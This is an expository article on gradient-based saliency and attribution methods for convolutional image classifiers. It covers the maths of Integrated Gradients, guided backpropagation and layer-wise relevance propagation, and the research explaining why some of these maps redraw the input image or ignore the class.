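# Failures of gradient-based saliency maps and the methods built to be more reliable

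## How gradient-based saliency maps are computed

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much that pixel supposedly mattered to one output of a neural network. People usually view it as a heat map over the image, with brighter areas for higher scores. Researchers also call saliency maps attribution maps or sensitivity maps. Developers use them to debug image classifiers, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest that such a map could show a doctor which part of a scan led the network to predict a condition.

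Most of the popular methods use derivatives of the network's output, so they take little compute, but their maps may not be reliable enough for the ways people use them. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, for simplified networks with random weights, two of these methods largely reproduce the input image. That same year, Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's learned weights.

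### The classifier and the backward pass

These networks are mostly convolutional classifiers, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes layer by layer. A convolutional layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer below. Each response then goes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero (ReLU(*t*) = max(*t*, 0)). Some layers add max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In the top layers, every unit is connected to every unit in the layer below, and the last of these layers outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes.

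Training uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule one layer at a time, from the output down, to compute the derivative of the error with respect to every weight. With the weights held fixed, the same procedure can start from a logit and continue down to the image, which gives the derivative of that logit with respect to every pixel. At a ReLU, the gradient from the layer above passes through unchanged if the unit's input was positive during the forward pass, and becomes zero otherwise. Much of what follows concerns the effects of changing this ReLU rule.

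### A question without an answer key

Which pixels mattered to a model's output is ambiguous even when the model is just a weighted sum, in which pixel *i* has value *x<sub>i</sub>* and weight *w<sub>i</sub>*. The pixel's importance could mean *w<sub>i</sub>*, the rate at which the sum changes as the pixel changes, or *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*, the pixel's contribution to the sum. A pixel with value zero contributes nothing, but changing it could change the sum a great deal. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel also depends on the values of others, so no single way of dividing credit among the pixels is clearly right.

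There is also usually no record of which pixels a network used, so a saliency map can't be checked against one. A person can label a photograph "dog" and draw a box around the dog, but the network may have relied on the grass. If a map highlights the grass, the classifier may have learned a bad habit or the map may be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish between a flaw in the model, a flaw in the saliency method and an artefact of altering the image. The exceptions are models built so that researchers know in advance what the output depends on.

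### Gradients, products and path integrals

Write *f<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) for the logit of class *c* on an image *x*. The gradient map is the plain derivative:

$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justified using the gradient with a first-order Taylor expansion. Near a given image, the network's output is approximately a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the gradient gives the weights. For colour images, they took the absolute value of the derivative and kept the largest of the three colour channels. Nie and colleagues use the term "saliency map" only for this map. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the logit rather than the softmax probability. They explained this choice when describing a related technique, which generates an image with a high score for a chosen class. The probability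 of one class can rise merely because the logits of the others fall.

Input×Gradient (IxG), which some authors write Gradient⊙Input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value:

$$\mathrm{IxG}_i(x) = x_i \,\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the weighted sum above, multiplying the gradient by the input gives exactly the contribution *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*. But the multiplication has side effects. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value zero, the map of a correctly classified black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. A sharp edge in the photograph can also create one in the map, even where the gradient has none.

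The attraction of IxG is completeness, the property that the pixel scores sum to the logit, or to its difference from the logit of some baseline image. As *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) puts it, completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". A score of 0.3 then stands for 0.3 units of the logit, where otherwise it is only more than 0.2. IxG is complete for any ReLU network without biases (the constants that layers often add to their weighted sums). The proof takes two lines:

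1. Multiplying the image by a number α > 0 multiplies every layer's output by α, so *f<sub>c</sub>*(α*x*) = α*f<sub>c</sub>*(*x*).
2. Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives Σ<sub>i</sub> *x<sub>i</sub>* ∂*f<sub>c</sub>*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* = *f<sub>c</sub>*(*x*).

The proof also holds with max pooling. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) state that IxG is complete only for linear functions. This is too narrow, because the proof also holds for bias-free ReLU networks, whose slope changes wherever a unit switches on or off. Biases do invalidate the first line of the proof, and the sum of the scores then differs from the logit by the biases' contribution.

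Biases also bring in saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues take a network with one input, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but it has been flat since *x* = 1, so at *x* = 2 the gradient is zero. The gradient map and IxG both give no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image *x*′, commonly a black one, to the actual image:

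$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the input changes by 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores always sum to *f<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) − *f<sub>c</sub>*(*x*′), whatever the network's biases. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. If the network has no biases and the baseline is all zeros, the gradient is the same at every point of the line and Integrated Gradients reduces to IxG.

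Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a credit of ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to *x*<sub>2</sub>. Both answers are valid because they compare the input with different baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate along a path, the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. This narrows the choice of path, but the user must still choose the baseline.

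SmoothGrad tackles a different complaint, that gradient maps look like static. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative itself jumps about at tiny scales. They followed the derivatives of one pixel while moving from an image to a slightly altered copy that no human could tell apart from it. The network classified every image on the way correctly, and yet the derivatives swung widely. So they add random noise to the image *n* times and average the maps:

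$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} G_i(x + \epsilon_m), \qquad \epsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking results, and the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. One can average any other gradient-based map in the same way. The signed average estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the network, but Sarpong and Commey write the formula with absolute values inside the average, and the result is not the gradient of any blurred version.

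### Dropping the negative signals

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation (GBP) change the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus designed DeconvNet to run a convolutional network in reverse, from a chosen unit down to the pixels. At each layer, it returns values to the positions max pooling took them from, applies a ReLU, and then applies the network's own filters, flipped. They reasoned that since the network's features are never negative after a ReLU, their reconstructions should not be negative either. Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet matches ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLU.

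Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network without max pooling, on which DeconvNet failed to produce recognizable pictures from the higher layers. Guided backpropagation was their substitute, and it combines the two rules. Let *y* be the input to a ReLU on the way up, *R* the signal that reaches it from above on the way down, and *T* the signal it passes on. With **1**[·] equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the rules are:

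$$T = \begin{cases} \mathbf{1}[y>0]\, R & \text{gradient map} \\ \mathbf{1}[R>0]\, R & \text{DeconvNet} \\ \mathbf{1}[y>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\, R & \text{guided backpropagation} \end{cases}$$

A negative *R* means that the unit pushes the chosen logit down. GBP and DeconvNet both discard negative signals, and DeconvNet also passes signals through units that were inactive. (Sundararajan and colleagues describe DeconvNet as passing signals only through active units, which is true of GBP but contradicts the definitions of DeconvNet given by Springenberg and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues.) The output of either method is generally no longer the derivative of the logit. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this and called it an "imputed" version of the gradient.

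A network with two input pixels, three hidden ReLU units and no biases can illustrate the consequences. The input is (2, 1). The hidden units compute *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, −*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, which equal 1, −1 and 3 before the ReLU and 1, 0 and 3 after it. The logit for class A is the sum of the hidden units weighted by (4, 3, −1), which is 4 + 0 − 3 = 1. The weights for class B are (1, 0, −2), so its logit is 1 + 0 − 6 = −5.

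For class A, backpropagation sends the weights 4, 3 and −1 to the hidden units as signals. The true gradient drops the 3 because the second unit was off, leaving 4·(1, −1) − 1·(1, 1) = (3, −5). DeconvNet drops only the −1, giving 4·(1, −1) + 3·(−1, 1) = (1, −1). GBP drops both the 3 and the −1, giving 4·(1, −1) = (4, −4). IxG multiplies the gradient by the input to get (6, −5), whose entries sum to the logit, 1. The last column shows the results of the same steps for class B.

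| Map | Class A (logit 1) | Class B (logit −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −5) | (−1, −3) |
| IxG | (6, −5) | (−2, −3) |
| DeconvNet | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| GBP | (4, −4) | (1, −1) |

Software normally rescales a map before showing it, and after rescaling the two GBP maps are identical. The two DeconvNet maps are identical even before rescaling. GBP also gives the first pixel a positive score for class B, although raising that pixel lowers B's logit. This happens because, for both classes, only the first hidden unit is both active and positively weighted, so GBP always returns a multiple of that unit's filter.

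A map is class-sensitive if it changes when computed for a different class. In the toy network, the gradient and IxG maps are class-sensitive and the other two are not. If class B had weighted the first unit negatively and the third positively, its GBP map would have been a multiple of (1, 1), and GBP would have been class-sensitive too. The toy network therefore shows only that the failure can happen, but Nie and colleagues observed it in a trained network. They gave VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet classifier, a picture of a tabby cat and computed maps for the top-scoring class and several random classes. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the DeconvNet and GBP maps stayed almost the same.

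### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, stops the backward pass early, usually at the last convolutional layer. Let *A<sup>k</sup>* be the grid of activations that the *k*-th filter of that layer produces, and *Z* the number of positions in the grid. The method averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per filter, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

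$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L^c_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

The resulting map is coarse. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the top convolutional layer outputs a grid of only 6 by 6 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and a grid like this has to be stretched over the whole image. The averaging also discards information about where in the grid the logit was sensitive to a filter, and Sarpong and Commey note that the map can therefore fail to reflect the prediction. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched map by the GBP map, pixel by pixel, to recover fine detail. All of that detail comes from GBP, so when the GBP map does not depend on the class, any class information in the product comes from the coarse map.

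Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015, has no derivatives in its definition. It starts with the logit as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it down layer by layer in shares. If unit *i* has activation *a<sub>i</sub>* and feeds unit *j* through weight *w<sub>ij</sub>*, the basic rule pays *i* in proportion to what it supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

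The other rules are variations on this fraction. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε, with the same sign as the denominator, to the denominator. This keeps the fraction from becoming very large when the sum is near zero, but a little relevance is lost at each layer. The gamma rule replaces every *w<sub>ij</sub>* by *w<sub>ij</sub>* + γ·max(*w<sub>ij</sub>*, 0), which favours positive weights. The z-plus rule, for layers whose inputs are never negative, replaces *w<sub>ij</sub>* by max(*w<sub>ij</sub>*, 0), which drops the negative weights. It is the limit of the gamma rule as γ goes to infinity.

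Under the basic rule, class A's logit of 1 in the small network splits into relevances of 4, 0 and −3 for the hidden units. The first unit's value of 1 came from +2 and −1, so its 4 splits into 8 and −4. The third unit's −3 splits into −2 and −1. Adding these up for each pixel gives (6, −5), which matches the IxG map. LRP under the epsilon rule equals IxG in any ReLU network without biases, provided ε is negligibly small. Sarpong and Commey credit this result to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Ancona and colleagues.

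The z-plus rule gives quite different maps. For both classes, only the first hidden unit makes a positive contribution, and only the first pixel contributes positively to that unit, so the maps are (1, 0) for class A and (−5, 0) for class B. Each map sums exactly to its class's logit, but both put the entire amount on the first pixel. A map can therefore satisfy completeness exactly while its pattern carries no information about which class it explains.

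### Faithfulness and good looks

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used. Sarpong and Commey distinguish it from plausibility, which is how well the map matches what a person would have marked. The two can differ completely. If a classifier recognizes dogs by the grass around them, a map that outlines the dog is plausible but unfaithful.

Early researchers judged saliency methods largely by how their images looked. Springenberg and colleagues recommended guided backpropagation (GBP) because its visualizations were cleaner and sharper than DeconvNet's. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) compared the methods on two photographs and treated the increasing sharpness, with GBP the sharpest, as progress in the field. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks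 in Image Classification* (2021) still presents GBP's advantage over the plain gradient as a slightly sharper image. Sharpness is not evidence about the network, because it can come from the photograph, as Smilkov and colleagues warned about multiplying the gradient by the input. They also allowed that the speckle in a raw gradient might accurately describe what the network does.

A few early checks tested more than how the maps looked. Simonyan and colleagues used a colour-segmentation program to turn gradient maps into object outlines, then entered a 2013 contest for locating objects in ImageNet photographs. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had been trained on object positions. That is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, but the result depended partly on the segmentation. The contest also scored only how well entries located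 objects, and a network may rely on other parts of an image to classify it.

Zeiler and Fergus tested more directly which parts of an image a classifier's output depends on by sliding a grey square across the image and recording the output. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball", for a ball in the same picture. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel, so looking only at a picture of that feature would have suggested the wrong part of the car.

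Smilkov and colleagues stated that no ground truth was available and judged the maps by eye on two criteria. The first was plausibility, meaning whether the highlights stayed on the object. The second was class sensitivity, meaning whether maps for two objects in the same photograph, such as a monkey and a spoon, highlighted the right ones. Class sensitivity is a fairer test, since a map that stays the same whichever class is named cannot explain why the network preferred one of them. However, a method could pass this test with maps that change from class to class but are wrong every time. In their comparison, GBP produced the sharpest maps but seemed to separate the two objects worst, and they left the reason as an open question.

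## Why guided backpropagation redraws the input image

Guided backpropagation (GBP) and DeconvNet give cleaner pictures than the gradient map, but their pictures barely change with the class. Nie and colleagues point out that the usual account of gradient-based maps can't explain this. That account treated a network as roughly linear near a given image, so that a map displays the weights the network has learned. But the three methods differ only in how they handle ReLUs, and a linear model has none, so all three would give the same map. Under this account, a network with random weights should also produce random noise, but when Nie and colleagues ran GBP on such a network, the cat in the input photograph was still recognizable.

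The explanation comes from working out what each method computes in a small random network. The argument that deeper networks and trained networks behave similarly relies much more on experiments.

### One layer of random filters

The network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. (Nie and colleagues count the input as a layer and call this a three-layer network.) Scale the image *x* to length 1 and cut it into *J* overlapping patches *y*<sup>(1)</sup>, …, *y*<sup>(J)</sup>, each with *p* values. The convolutional layer has *N* filters *w*<sup>(1)</sup>, …, *w*<sup>(N)</sup>, also with *p* values each. If *V<sub>ij,k</sub>* is the weight that connects filter *i* at patch *j* to class *k*, the logit is

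$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} V_{ij,k}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w^{(i)}\cdot y^{(j)}\big)$$

Every entry of the filters and of *V* is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *c*.

The backward pass starts at logit *k*, so the signal that reaches filter *i* at patch *j* is just the weight *V<sub>ij,k</sub>*. The method applies its ReLU rule to that signal, multiplies it by the filter, and adds the result to the pixels of patch *j*. Lemma 1 writes all three maps in one formula:

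$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{i,j} h(V_{ij,k})\,D_j^{T}\,\tilde w^{(i,j)}$$

The matrix *D<sub>j</sub>* cuts patch *j* out of the image, its transpose pastes a patch back in the same place, and *Z<sub>k</sub>* rescales the finished map. The methods differ only in the factors *h*(*V*) and *w̃*. A filter "fires" on a patch if its response *w*·*y* is positive.

| Map | Weight factor *h*(*V*) | Filter factor *w̃* |
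|---|---|---|
| Gradient | *V* | *w* if the filter fires, otherwise 0 |
| DeconvNet | max(*V*, 0) | *w* in every case |
| GBP | max(*V*, 0) | *w* if the filter fires, otherwise 0 |

So each map is a weighted sum of filters, and the class affects it only through *V*. The DeconvNet row does not depend on the image at all, so in this network DeconvNet returns the same map for every photograph.

### How the filters add up to the image

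Theorem 1 states that if *N* is large enough, the GBP map is approximately *x* for every class *k*. The proof replaces the sum over filters with *N* times the average term. Since *V* and the filters are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, and each is easy to compute.

The weight factor is a normal variable with its negative values set to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V,0)] = \int_0^\infty \frac{v}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,c}\,e^{-v^2/2c^2}\,dv = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,c$$

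For the filter factor, split *w* into a part along the patch *y* and a part perpendicular to it. Whether the filter fires depends only on the first part. That part is a normal variable that the ReLU sets to zero when negative, so its mean is again *c*/√(2π). The perpendicular part is as likely to point one way as the other whether or not the filter fires, so its mean is zero. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde w] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

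The average of the filters that fire on a patch is a copy of the patch, even if no single filter resembles it. Random filters point in all directions, and the forward ReLU removes the half that point away from the patch. The backward ReLU then keeps the weights on the remaining filters positive, so they add up instead of cancelling.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, illustrate the same idea in two dimensions with eight weight vectors, and show that the weights need not be Gaussian as long as they are isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. When they randomized VGG-16 with isotropic, non-Gaussian weights drawn uniformly from a ring, the maps matched the input about as well as with Gaussian weights. When they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours some directions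 over others, the match was much worse and the colours were distorted. Zheng and colleagues say the earlier theory predicts this wrongly, but Nie and colleagues proved only that Gaussian weights are sufficient, not that they are necessary.

Nie and colleagues have corrected the proof of Theorem 1 and credit Leon Sixt with finding the error. The original proof gave both means as √(2/π)*c*, twice the right value, because it left the zeros produced by the ReLU out of the average. Rescaling the map removes the factor of two, so the theorem did not change. The corrected proof still treats the filters that don't fire as lying in the plane perpendicular to the patch, when their contribution is exactly zero, but this doesn't affect the result because the mean is zero either way.

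### From patches to the whole picture

Each patch comes back scaled to the same length, and the map is the sum of these patches pasted into place:

$$s_k(x) \approx \frac{N c^2}{2\pi Z_k}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{D_j^{T}D_j}{\|y^{(j)}\|}\right)x$$

The matrix in brackets is diagonal, so every pixel of *x* reappears multiplied by a positive number. To recover *x* itself, Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same length, and they ignore the borders of the image, where fewer patches overlap. In real photographs, patches differ in length. Suppose one patch is (0.3, 0.4) and another, in shadow, is (0.03, 0.04). Their lengths are 0.5 and 0.05, and both become (0.6, 0.8). The map is therefore more accurately described as the input with its local brightness evened out. Outlines and textures remain, so a person can still recognize the cat, and the rest of the argument does not need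 an exact copy.

The number of filters the approximation needs depends on the patch size. For an error of at most ε in the average filter, Nie and colleagues give an upper bound of Õ(*p*/ε²), where *p* is the number of input values per patch and the tilde hides further factors. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels has 27 values, so for an error of 0.1 the formula gives 27/0.01 = 2,700 filters, which they describe as at most of order 10³. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, so for an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, *p* is 150,528 and the formula gives about 15 million hidden units. A clear GBP picture therefore depends on small filters as well as the backward ReLU.

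### Why the other two maps are noise

In the same network, the gradient map and the DeconvNet map both approach Gaussian noise (Theorem 2), because one of the two factors in each averages to zero. The gradient map keeps only the filters that fire, which point towards the patch on average, but it multiplies them by *V*, whose mean is zero, so about half the filters are added and half are subtracted. DeconvNet has only positive weights, but it includes every filter, and the mean of all the filters is zero. Only GBP has two factors with non-zero means, so its sum grows in proportion to *N*, while the other two grow only like √*N*.

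The logits of a random network depend on the pixels in a patternless way, so the gradient map is correct to show noise. The guided backpropagation (GBP) map shows a cat, although the network has learned nothing about cats.

DeconvNet maps also look like the photograph in practice, which seems to contradict the theorem. This happens because of max pooling, which the small network lacks. When a pooling layer follows the ReLU, the backward pass returns the signal only to the unit that had the largest value in its window. Since no value is negative after a ReLU, that unit's value is usually positive. Pooling therefore removes most of the filters that point away from the patch, as the forward ReLU does in GBP, and DeconvNet's formula becomes approximately that of GBP.

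Nie and colleagues derive this by assuming that pooling picks a unit if and only if it fired. It is doubtful that pooling picks every unit that fired, because it keeps only one unit per window, and a window of four often contains two or three that fired. They acknowledge that such exceptions always remain, so DeconvNet can never recover the input perfectly, however many filters there are, and they suggest that this may cause the texture-like patterns in its maps. The argument still holds when pooling drops some units that fired, because the filters of the units it keeps point towards their patches on average, which is enough for the sum of those filters to resemble the image.

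### Deep and trained networks

For deeper random networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signal passed back to the first layer resembles the small network's random top weights *V*, which are independent Gaussian values with mean zero. If so, the same derivation applies. Their proof treats whether a unit fires as independent of any single one of its weights, because so many other weights also affect it.

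This approximation is questionable because the dependence, though tiny for one weight, adds up over many units. The same dependence makes the average filter point along the patch in Theorem 1. If we apply that theorem one layer higher, with the first layer's activations in place of the patch, the signal coming down should resemble those activations, which are never negative and so do not have mean zero. Zheng and colleagues also note that the signal and the activations stop being independent after the first backward step, so the one-layer proof cannot simply be repeated.

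They repair the argument with a theorem about a hidden layer whose weight vectors all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another. Under these conditions, a backward signal proportional to the activations produces a map at least as similar to the input as the map produced by a signal of independent random values. Image recovery at one layer therefore helps recovery at the layer below. They tested this on VGG-16 by applying the GBP rule to progressively more layers, starting from the top, and the ordinary gradient rule to the rest. The map became more similar to the image as more layers used the GBP rule. Nie and colleagues' conclusion about deep random networks therefore still holds, although the signal from above is probably not the zero-mean noise they describe.

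The similarity was clearly lower with trained weights, which are neither isotropic nor nearly perpendicular. Nie and colleagues have no theorem for trained networks, but they offer two observations. The first is that trained filters cover only some directions, so some patches fall into a "dead zone" where no filter fires. First-layer filters mostly detect edges, so flat patches tend to vanish from the map, and higher layers remove more patches, leaving a partial copy of the input.

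The second observation is meant to explain why the partial copy is the same for every class. Nie and colleagues picked two units at random from the first fully connected layer of trained VGG-16 and plotted histograms of their incoming weights. Both histograms looked like narrow bell curves and were almost identical. They inferred that the GBP maps of any two units in that layer are nearly the same, so how the layers above weight them makes little difference.

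Similar histograms do not establish that the maps will be similar. Two long lists of independent Gaussian numbers have nearly identical histograms but are nearly perpendicular as vectors, so a linear backward pass could turn them into very different maps. The backward ReLU makes the inference more plausible, because removing the negative values leaves the two lists with a good deal in common. Still, the evidence for trained networks comes from the maps researchers computed.

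### The experiments

Nie and colleagues first compared two networks with random weights, a convolutional one with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden units. When the input was the photograph of the tabby cat, only GBP on the convolutional network produced a recognizable picture. The gradient map and DeconvNet produced noise on both networks, as did GBP on the fully connected one.

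These filters have 147 values each, so the formula *p*/ε² gives 14,700 filters for an error of 0.1. But 256 were enough, which suggests that a picture can be recognizable despite much larger errors. Overlap probably helps too, because the filters move two pixels at a time, so each pixel lies in about 12 patches, and the errors of different patches partly cancel.

They then varied the number of hidden units, shrinking the image to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network to keep the computation manageable. More units gave clearer GBP pictures in both networks, but 70,000 hidden units in the fully connected network gave worse pictures than 64 filters in the convolutional one. When they added max pooling to the small convolutional network, DeconvNet produced a recognizable picture instead of noise, as predicted, and the other two maps hardly changed. On VGG-16 with random weights, both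 GBP and DeconvNet reproduced the fine detail of the photograph, including the background.

To measure class sensitivity, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 images from the ImageNet test set, picked two classes at random for each, and computed the distance between the two classes' maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient map than for GBP or DeconvNet, whether VGG-16 was trained or had random weights. In the trained network, DeconvNet's maps differed slightly more than GBP's. The small distances show that GBP and DeconvNet maps depend little on the class. Gradient maps differ greatly between classes even in a random network, which has learned nothing, so a large distance is not evidence that a map is informative.

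In another experiment, Nie and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, to alter a photograph of a panda until a trained VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the GBP and DeconvNet maps stayed nearly the same. Nie and colleagues take the change in the gradient map as confirmation that it highlights the pixels that matter to the decision. That goes too far, because the derivatives that Smilkov and colleagues followed also varied widely while the class stayed the same. The experiment is better evidence against GBP and DeconvNet, which gave nearly the same explanation for "panda" and "busby".

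The last experiment shows which weights a GBP map does depend on. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left all later layers random. VGG-16 has five blocks of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. As the trained part grew from the first block to the start of the fifth, the background faded from the map. Loading the remaining trained weights hardly changed the map, even though they include the weights of the fully connected layers, which turn image features into class scores.

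In an otherwise trained network, randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the guided backpropagation map. Randomizing only the first layer of the third block left the map sharp but brought back much of the background, while randomizing only the first layer of the fifth block left it sharp and free of background. The early layers therefore have the most influence on the map.

GBP maps reflect what the network has learned, since trained convolutional layers remove the background and random ones do not. These results don't quite fit Nie and colleagues' statement that GBP and DeconvNet are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Compared side by side, the maps from trained VGG-16 looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel its neighbour to the left, but the edge detector could not filter out background. So a GBP map can show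 which parts of a photograph get through the convolutional layers, but not which class those parts counted for.

Similar experiments on ResNet-50, a deeper network in which some connections skip layers, gave much the same results, but the maps also had grid-like patterns. Nie and colleagues guessed that the skip connections cause these patterns, but did not analyse them.

### Rules that keep only positive terms

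Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has a related failure, and the proof of it also covers trained weights. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) studies the z-plus rule, under which each unit distributes its relevance to the units below in proportion to their positive contributions. The paper shows that a long chain of such steps loses nearly all information about the layers where it started.

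One backward step of the z-plus rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Each column lists how one upper unit's relevance splits among the lower units, and its entries sum to 1. Take a small example in which every layer has two units and the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^4 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.575 & 0.567 \\ 0.425 & 0.433 \end{pmatrix}$$

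After one step, relevance that started on the first unit splits 70 to 30, and relevance that started on the second splits 40 to 60. After four steps, the splits are 57.5 to 42.5 and 56.7 to 43.3, so the bottom layer receives almost the same pattern wherever the relevance starts.

In general, each column of the product of all the matrices is the pixel map for relevance that starts on one upper unit. Adding a layer on top replaces these maps with mixtures of them, and no map enters a mixture with a negative weight. Geometrically, the maps are arrows that span a cone, and a mixture without negative weights can't leave the cone. The widest angle between two maps can therefore never grow. Sixt and colleagues prove that it shrinks to zero as the number of layers goes to infinity, provided that:

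- the matrices settle down to a limit;
- there is a maximum layer size;
- no matrix has a column of zeros;
- the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns that are perpendicular.

For columns without negative entries, being perpendicular means sharing no lower unit.

When all the columns point in the same direction, the product is a rank-one matrix. It can be written as *uγ*<sup>T</sup>, where *u* is a fixed pixel pattern and *γ* is a list of multipliers. For any relevance *v* that arrives from above,

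$$(u\gamma^{T})\,v = (\gamma\cdot v)\,u$$

The bracket on the right is a single number, so the layers above can change the brightness or sign of the map but not its pattern. The network in the previous section reached this state after only two layers, with z-plus maps of (1, 0) for class A and (−5, 0) for class B. Rescaling the maps for display would hide even the change in brightness.

A theorem about infinitely many layers matters in practice only if convergence is fast, because VGG-16 has just 16 layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with shapes like those of VGG-16, treating each convolution as if its filters were one pixel wide. When the matrices had no negative entries, the columns of their product became identical, to within the computer's numerical precision, after seven multiplications. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed this only slightly.

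Units in convolutional layers connect only to nearby units, so the pattern becomes fixed separately at each location, while the amount of relevance can still differ between locations. If the fully connected layers at the top of VGG-16 also follow the z-plus rule, they fix those amounts too, up to a common factor.

### Which methods converge

The theorem covers every method built on the z-plus rule, including the z-plus version of LRP, Excitation Backprop, and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which also uses other rules designed never to produce negative values. It does not cover GBP or DeconvNet. Both methods clip the signal at each ReLU during the backward pass, so the pass is not a product of fixed matrices, and the filters they multiply by have negative entries. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether their saliency maps are also insensitive to the later layers.

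Sixt and colleagues' measure, cosine similarity convergence, doesn't require choosing a class to explain. They replace the real relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, run the method's backward pass on each, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two results at every layer below. A value of 1 means the results point in the same direction, so the method has lost everything that distinguished the two starting vectors. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images, on trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks.

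All the methods they measured reached a cosine of at least 0.99, except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, which passes down differences between a unit's activation and its activation on a reference input. The z-plus rule was among the fastest to converge and exceeded 0.999999 even on a six-layer network. For GBP, this measurement provides evidence about trained networks, which Nie and colleagues' weight histograms could not provide.

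The maps were consistent with the measurements. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a random class, using structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The methods split into the same two groups when Sixt and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers, a test from Adebayo and colleagues.

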